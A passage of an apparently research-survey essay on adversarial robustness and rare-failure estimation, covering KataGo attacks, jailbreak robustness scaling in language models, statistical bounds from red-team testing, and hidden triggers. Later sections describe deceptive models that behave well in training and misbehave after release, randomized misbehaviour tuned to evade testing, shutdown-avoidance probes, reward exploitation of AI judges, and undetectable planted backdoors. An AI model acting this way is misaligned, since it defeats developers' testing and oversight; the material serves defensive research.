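KataGo's developer gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Rings come in an enormous number of kinds. A ring may be large or small, the stones inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided, and it may be racing to capture a neighbouring group before that group captures it. Each combination can call for a different response. KataGo learns ordinary fights well because they come up constantly in self-play, but rings rarely do, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. It is therefore likely to have many separate flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so it has no reason to look for the rest after finding one.

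Perez and colleagues saw the same narrowing when their question-writing model kept returning to invisibility. In Go, the defence was built on such a search, so each round trained KataGo against only one or two kinds of ring, and the next attacker found another.

The gift attack has a different origin. The rule about repeated positions rarely changes which move is best, and the shape the attack uses is usually harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network learned to treat it as always harmless. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

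In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They report that this cut an attack program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement, but Tseng and colleagues describe the test as using cyclic positions from the 2022 attack. Defending against old attacks was the easier problem, and KataGo's December 2023 network had already stopped losing to the original attacker. KataGo's developers were still repairing individual blind spots in 2025, according to the notes on the project's *Extra Networks* page.

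### The cost of attack and defence in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger language models would do better. Several of them work at FAR.AI, which also did much of the Go research. They mostly tested models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because each text then has a clear correct answer, just as a Go game has a clear winner. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of word fragments to the text to make the model change its answer. The strongest attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose which fragments to swap.

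Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to bring the success rate down to a given level, although each round took more compute.

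The attacker can also spend more, however. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changes as the defender spends more on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means

$$A \approx k\,D^{\,b}$$

where $D$ is the defender's compute, $A$ is the compute the attacker needs, and $k$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. In every model they studied, $b$ was less than 1. If $b$ were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

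The value of $k$ changes with model size. For the same amount of adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this projection extends well beyond the sizes tested. A developer can benefit from scale only by continuing to build larger models, because the trend for any one model favours the attacker.

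The projection is also least reliable for attacks that the model has not trained on. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the researchers placed the attacking string shortly before the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they placed it at the beginning, no model kept much. The beginning of a text is a common place to put an attack, so this protection is narrow. Howe and colleagues found that the defender is at an even greater disadvantage when the attack is new.

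*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a later, more encouraging result with chat models. Its method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The paper then tests the defender with attack programs that adapt to it.

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| After Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
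| After AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's training carried over to attack programs it had not used, but it worked best against those that resemble its own attacker. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which write attacks in readable language as that attacker does, fell by about four-fifths or more. GCG, which produces strings of nonsense, still succeeded a quarter of the time. Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, shows the reverse pattern and helped most against GCG, so resemblance cannot fully explain the results.

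### Can repeated training converge on a robust system?

Shah and colleagues doubted whether adversarial search can "bottom out" in a robust model. Much depends on how far each repair reaches. Suppose that a system has $N$ weaknesses and that each round of training finds one of them. If a repair removes only the weakness that the search found, $N-k$ remain after $k$ rounds. If each repair also removes a share $g$ of the others, the number left is roughly

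$$N\,(1-g)^{k}$$

Starting from 10,000 weaknesses, nine rounds leave 9,991 in the first case and about 20 in the second if $g$ is one half. Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about which case is closer to the truth.

The longer record supports the pessimists. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet seriously tried to break. It gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms the world economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These are personal estimates from early 2023, before most of the experiments described here. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds that the attacker always moves last and can adapt to whatever defence the developer has deployed.

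One reason for optimism is that nobody has repeated the cycle of attack and retraining for very long. Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any fixed attack took little compute, and in their nine rounds the attacker used about 18 times as much compute as the defender. If researchers could find attacks much faster, KataGo could train on thousands of them instead of nine. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough attacks might defend a Go program fully. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem gives this idea some support, although training may never reach the equilibrium.

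Defenders eventually won a similar contest in cryptography. According to the FAR.AI essay, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades. DES, a standard cipher from 1975, fell in 1999, but its successor AES has withstood intense study since 2001. The comparison with adversarial training is imperfect, because cryptographers designed AES as a new cipher instead of patching DES after each attack. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that a robust Go program may need significant changes to its design, such as training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

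The evidence from Go suggests that adversarial training, as researchers have practised it so far, gives only limited protection against new attacks. The defended programs were harder to beat, so the training did help against more than the particular attacks it used. But it did not help much more widely, even though nearly all the attacks used the same basic idea. A language model has far more ways to fail than a Go program, and its developers cannot check the result by counting points on a board.

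### Would it be enough to make attacks expensive?

A system may not need to be perfectly robust. The FAR.AI essay considers the problem solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures continue. Computer security already works this way. Most operating systems probably contain flaws that would let an attacker take control remotely, but finding one takes more skill and money than most criminals have.

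This reply is strongest when the harm requires sustained effort by a person. Somebody who wants help with a weapon has to get past the safeguards repeatedly, with limited time and a risk of discovery, so making attacks harder deters some people who might have tried. But the added difficulty has to be large, since doubling the time an attack takes, as Redwood did, would deter very few people.

An attack can also become easier after the first success. The cyclic attack took thousands of GPU-days to discover, but a human expert can now play it without a computer. A jailbreak may spread in the same way once somebody publishes it. Developers therefore have to notice an attack and update their systems before many people use it. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that change while the attacker is still learning, because their experiments trained the attacker against a fixed system.

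The cost of finding an attack offers less protection when the attacker is another AI system. When developers train a model to satisfy an AI judge, the training works as a continuous search for the judge's weaknesses, and the developer pays for it. The FAR.AI essay describes this as the most worrying case. People can correct the judge during training, but only if they notice the exploit in time.

The argument is different for malign failures, where the effort comes from the model rather than an attacker. Christiano and Redwood both argued that a model is unlikely to fail this way by accident, and the Go results do not refute this. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, it is still playing to win but has misjudged the position, so the failure is benign in Christiano's sense. Adversarial training might leave thousands of such misjudgements in place and still remove a harmful aim, if that aim affects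 the model's behavior on the inputs that the search reaches. But how hard it is for an outsider to attack the model is a poor measure of safety against malign failures, because a model with a harmful aim could act on it without being attacked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that attacks designed to draw out harmful responses have become harder, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It recommends combining several layers of safeguards, so that a failure in one does not by itself lead to harm.

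## What does a search that finds nothing say about the failures that remain?

If developers attack and retrain a model for long enough, their search will stop finding failures. This may mean that few failures remain, or only that the search is missing them. How much a clean result proves depends mainly on how the testers chose their inputs.

### The bound from random tests

The simplest case is a test on random inputs from ordinary use. Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of these inputs. A single test passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

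$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 30,000 failures. To lower this upper bound to one failure per billion uses, the developers would need three billion tests with no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this.

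Drug researchers use the same formula, the "rule of 3", for side effects that no patient had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the judge in an AI test. If the judge detects only half of all failures, a clean run limits the rate of detected failures to $3/n$, and the rate of all failures could be twice that.

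The tests also have to be independent. A search might test 100 rewordings of each of 1,000 requests. If the model treats every rewording of a request alike, those 100,000 tests provide no more evidence than 1,000 tests would, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

Random testing is therefore a poor way to compare very reliable systems. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst filters differed by a single miss. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour will be by running models on prompts that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method is also less precise when the behaviour is rare.

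### When real use differs from the test

The bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. The law firm's email assistant failed when a request combined three features that each occur in one request in a hundred, which happened in one request in a million. A set of 100,000 random tests would miss this failure about 90% of the time.

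Suppose the firm introduces a template that asks for "everything relevant" to be attached, and all its staff use it. One of the three features is then present in every request, and the failure rate rises to one in 10,000. This is more than three times the bound from the clean test, although the assistant has not changed.

The bound is even less useful against someone looking for failures. An employee who wanted to leak the file could write requests with all three features and succeed every time.

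### Why a targeted search gives no such bound

A targeted search, like the one over categories of queries, tests inputs that seem likely to make the system fail, so it usually finds more failures. But it doesn't draw inputs in the proportions in which users send them, so even if 100,000 targeted attempts find no failures, we can't use the formula to infer how often the system fails in ordinary use. The attempts are also rarely independent.

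A search that finds no failures can still help estimate how likely the same attacker is to find one. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs and asking how likely that process is to produce one that causes a failure. If the team made $n$ independent attempts without success, $3/n$ is an upper bound on the chance that another attempt of the same kind would succeed. A team with different methods or more resources might have a much better chance.

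Jones and colleagues note that a search that optimises for failures may find ones too rare to ever come up in practice. It may also miss common failures because it varies the wrong part of the input or stops at a local peak.

To illustrate how much a long search can miss, Christiano supposed that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. After $t$ seconds, the attacker has found about $\log_2 t$ failures, so each doubling of the search time adds only about one. The attacker would find 16 failures in a day, 24 in a year, and 34 in a thousand years.

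In this example, the 24th failure appears after 194 days and the 25th after 388. Between the two, the developers could search for more than six months without finding anything, while an unlimited number of failures remained. Christiano's numbers are invented, but he thought the world would always be far more complex than any training procedure, and so would expose kinds of failure the attacker had not found.

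### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information. Because models sample their responses, a query that drew a refusal may have had one chance in 10,000 of drawing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability:

$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \Pr_{o\sim M(x)}\big[B(o)=1\big]$$

Here $o$ is a response that the model $M$ samples for query $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour in question. A thousand queries may all pass a test even though some came much closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows regularly with the number of queries, so it can be forecast.

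Suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, so that a tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest probability will be $10^{-2}$ among 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ among 100,000. A test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing. Yet a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that elicits the harmful response about one time in ten.

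The actual method uses more than two points. It first converts each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}})$, which rises with the probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

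$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they solve $\log(1/n) = a\psi + b$ for $\psi$, the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, and convert it back into a probability. In the earlier example, the straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

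Many small risks can also add up. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one harmful response, which they could calculate without repeated sampling.

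In a second set of experiments, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They wanted to forecast whether any system prompt would lead it to choose such an answer.

The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

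| What the researchers forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, dangerous substances (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
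| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. For dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

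The probability of one particular response is only a stand-in for the real risk, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. They used only substances for which every query in a test set of 100 had an elicitation probability below one half. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether a larger set would contain a query with a probability above one half.

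The forecasts were less useful for planning a search. The researchers used them to decide whether an attacker with a fixed budget should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. Their choice was correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

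### What the forecasts leave out

In these experiments, the deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating a billion queries. A billion uses is six orders of magnitude more than a thousand test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but their results do not show that it will.

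Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so their forecasts have the same weakness as the $3/n$ bound. Attackers may change their queries after seeing how the model responds, and ordinary users may find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts using real traffic after release, which would partly address this problem.

Because the forecast relies on the ten highest scores, it also depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. A small set may not reach the range where the straight line holds. If a model fails only on queries containing a particular trigger, and no test query contains it, the ten highest scores may show no sign of the failure.

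Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, because it can require many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

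To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make it unsafe, and sample from this version instead. They then correct for the change using a technique called importance sampling. If the original model is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe one to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

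The estimates also showed that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones. Estimates for a whole test set were more useful, and with extreme value theory they could accurately predict the average and worst-case risk on new queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst result on a larger set.

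### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Elicitation probabilities deal with chance in the model's responses, but a model that always answers a given input in the same way can still fail on one input in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such a rate without testing billions of inputs. They call the problem low probability estimation. For a model $M$, an input distribution $D$ and a test $C$ that gives 1 when the output is bad, the aim is to estimate

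$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,C(M(x))=1\,\big]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling to detect. Both researchers were at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that studies the problem as a way to make AI systems safer.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular word fragment as its next output, and they selected fragments that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs, so they could check the estimates of these rates. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost never produce the chosen output.

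One family of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and corrects for how much more often each input appears than under the original distribution $p$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[C(M(x))=1\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right]$$

For example, suppose $q$ makes every failing input 10,000 times as common, and 20 of 1,000 inputs drawn from it fail. Each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate in ordinary use is 20 divided by 10 million, or two in a million. A targeted search normally can't provide such an estimate. Ziegler and colleagues thought there was probably no unbiased way to measure their filter's failure rate more precisely than by random sampling. Importance sampling is unbiased, but the tester must know how likely each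 input is under both $q$ and the ordinary distribution, which is rarely possible for real text.

Wu and Hilton tested two versions. One adjusts the probability of each fragment in the input separately, according to how strongly that fragment pushes the model towards the target output. The other changes one fragment at a time, similar to the attack program GCG, so it can find fragments that matter only in combination. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

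### Extrapolating from the model's activations

The other family, activation extrapolation, does not need to find a failing input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure.

In a thousand random requests to the email assistant, each of the three dangerous features appears about ten times, but all three will almost certainly never appear together. Someone who knew from the assistant's internals that the combination causes a leak could still estimate its frequency by multiplying three chances of one in a hundred, which gives one in a million. This estimate is correct if the features are independent, but too low if they tend to occur together.

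Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target output. It can be wrong because the method treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

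Both families did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. To compare them, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this, because they would not know the true probabilities.

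*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it had found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided this, but its estimates tended to be too high.

They also introduced a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many possible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats the process until some produce that output. If one activation in ten survives each of six steps, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with Quadratic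 Logit Decomposition on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation despite its weaker results because it could offer a new way to train models. If an estimate of the failure rate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can adjust the parameters to reduce the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. When the search finds no failing input, the estimate is already zero, so gradient descent cannot lower it further.

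An estimate from activations can be above zero even when nobody has seen the failure. The email assistant's developers could therefore train the assistant to lower the estimated chance of a leak, even without a request that causes one. Wu and Hilton describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training.

They illustrate the difference with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No practical search could find an input that produces a chosen code. But the codes behave like random numbers, so anyone can estimate the probability of a particular one as $2^{-256}$.

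However, the method's accuracy depends on its assumptions. Training might lower the estimate without lowering the real failure rate, for instance by making two parts of the activations depend on each other in a way the calculation doesn't account for. Christiano raised a similar concern about using interpretability tools to find failures and train them away. Doing this often enough might remove the failures the tools can detect and leave the others in place.

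The Alignment Research Center's essay gives an example of how a calculation can go wrong when it describes each layer of a network separately. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree. But if the calculation cannot track how the property is computed, it treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

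The essay acknowledges that accurate estimates are probably impossible in general, but argues that rougher ones could still reveal malign failures. Like Redwood, it assumes that a well-behaved system would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident. A system that sometimes chose to cause one would do so far more often, even if still very rarely. The estimate would only have to distinguish these two cases.

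### Estimates without any sampling

In 2026, the organisation reported a method that runs no inputs through the network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking the average of each activation, how activations vary together, and more detailed statistics of the same kind.

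On simple networks with four hidden layers, the best versions had about 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. They were especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, random sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method estimated the probabilities of events a hundred times rarer than that with an average error below 30%.

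Wu and colleagues also used such estimates to train a very small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The result shows that gradient descent can use an estimate made without samples. They did not use the method to remove a rare failure.

The method's main limitation is that it works well only on networks with random parameters, and its accuracy declines as networks get deeper. Training adds structure to a network that the calculation does not take into account. The researchers think information about how training shaped the network could fill this gap. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of finding an algorithm that can match sampling by using an explanation of the network's structure, even if no human could understand that explanation.

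Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the input distribution that the developers chose. They could choose one wide enough to give every possible input some small probability, but the inputs that matter might then make up too small a share to stand out. The organisation's 2024 essay describes a harder case, in which a deceptive system expects a particular input after release and plans to misbehave when it appears. If the developers do not know about that input or cannot produce it, their estimate may miss the danger entirely.

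## Can a model fail only on inputs that no search can produce?

Christiano devised an example of a failure that developers could describe exactly but not trigger. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains these primes, in which case it behaves as badly as it can.

### The factoring example

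Multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed only at the 24th prime, 89. Checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get longer. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260. RSA-2048 is more than twice as long, and if someone factored it too, the example would still work with a longer number.

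An attacker who can only write inputs gets nowhere with this model:

1. Trying many different inputs doesn't help. The chance that a random string of digits matches one of the primes is less than one in $10^{300}$.
2. Refining near misses doesn't help, because there are none. The model behaves equally well whether a guess is wrong in one digit or in all of them, so the judge's scores give the attacker no direction.
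3. Understanding the model doesn't help. An attacker who has found the condition in the model's parameters still needs the factors.
4. Without a failing input, the developers have nothing to train on, so the condition stays in place.
5. After release, somebody may publish the factors, and the model may read them.

The third step holds however clever the attacker is, because any program that could reliably make this model fail could also factor RSA-2048. An attacker who could alter the model's internal activations might avoid having to factor the number by making the model register a correct answer, which is the idea behind latent adversarial training.

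*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops Christiano's proposals, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The date is a more ordinary case. A tester can type a future date into a prompt, but can't supply that year's real news if the model checks for it to confirm the date. A model's failure could even depend on something that may not exist, in which case the developers couldn't show that the condition could ever be met.

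### What the example assumes about the model

The essay assumes a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training to pursue a different aim later. Such a model must have an aim that extends beyond training, and must understand that training would change it if it revealed that aim. It must also be able to recognise the solution to its puzzle, which for RSA-2048 means multiplying two numbers of about 309 digits each, and must expect that solution to reach it while it is still in use. The factors of RSA-2048 might not arrive for decades, so a real deceptive model would probably choose a more convenient signal.

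It might also do without a signal. The essay considers a model that cannot distinguish training from real use and therefore misbehaves at random, hoping that the first occasion falls after release. If it misbehaves with probability $q$ on each input, its chance of passing $n$ tests and then misbehaving at least once in $m$ uses is

$$(1-q)^n\,\big[1-(1-q)^m\big]$$

If there are as many tests as uses, the best choice of $q$ gives the model a 25% chance of success. With a million tests and a billion uses, a $q$ of about seven in a billion raises that chance to about 99%. Unlike the factoring trigger, which defeats a search of any length, random misbehaviour depends on there being far more uses than tests.

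### Triggers that cryptography can hide

A dishonest developer can plant a trigger even in a model that has no aims of its own. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision by slightly altering an application. It could then sell approvals by telling customers which digits of the requested amount to change.

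One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ treats part of every input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $z$:

$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases} h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is not a valid signature of } m\\ \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

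Here $h$ is the original classifier. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature. This construction is like the factoring example but has a proof, and it works for any classifier.

The proof does not rule out finding the mechanism by reading the model's parameters. An inspector might notice the part that checks signatures, which the construction does not hide. A different construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can see everything, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network. Each has one hidden layer whose parameters are chosen at random and stay fixed during training. The attacker tampers only with these random numbers and trains the rest of the network honestly.

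| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | One-hidden-layer networks with random cosine or ReLU units |
| Access under which nobody can detect the backdoor | Inputs and outputs only | Full access, including parameters and training data |
| Finding a triggered input | Infeasible without the key, even with the parameters | No comparable guarantee |
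| Effect of seeing one triggered input | Does not help anyone make another | Can reveal how to trigger any input |
| Mathematical assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |

"Nobody" here means no tester whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. One-way functions, which much of cryptography relies on, are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *ServeGuard* (2026) notes that later work has also produced backdoors that are statistically undetectable from the parameters, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal them.

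These results limit what any test of robustness can prove. Suppose a form of adversarial training produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks just as robust, even though every input can be slightly altered to fool it.

More training would not necessarily fix such a model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the training objective. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, though, so this is better evidence that such networks are possible than that they would go unnoticed.

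### Triggers that a model learns from examples

Neither construction resembles the way a language model normally acquires a behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who plant a trigger only by supplying training examples with the wrong responses. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn from 10,000 examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either.

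Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

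A trigger that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct must therefore enter a model some other way, for instance if somebody writes it directly into the parameters. But the argument assumes the defender already has a set of known triggers, while an attacker in adversarial training is usually still looking for the first one. The argument also concerns only learning the rule, and in the factoring example everybody can know the rule and still be unable to produce an input that satisfies it.

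Kaneko found that a defender with access to the parameters could often obtain examples of the triggering inputs. The triggers required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. A published search program proposed likely strings, and the defender checked which inputs set off the bad response. This provided good enough examples for triggers of up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten. The search also relied on specifying the bad response in advance, which developers cannot do when they fear an unknown failure.

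### Removing a trigger without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) discuss methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare these methods to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$ with $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$, and a user submits a suspicious input $x$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

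$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

With a suitable choice of $r$, each question on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The defender repeats the calculation with other values of $r$ and takes a typical result, which makes an error much less likely.

The full methods work for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, and they assume nothing about the model except what the defender can check, but they assume a lot about the task. They do not yet extend to language models, because nobody knows how to recover the right reply to an email from the replies to random emails. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

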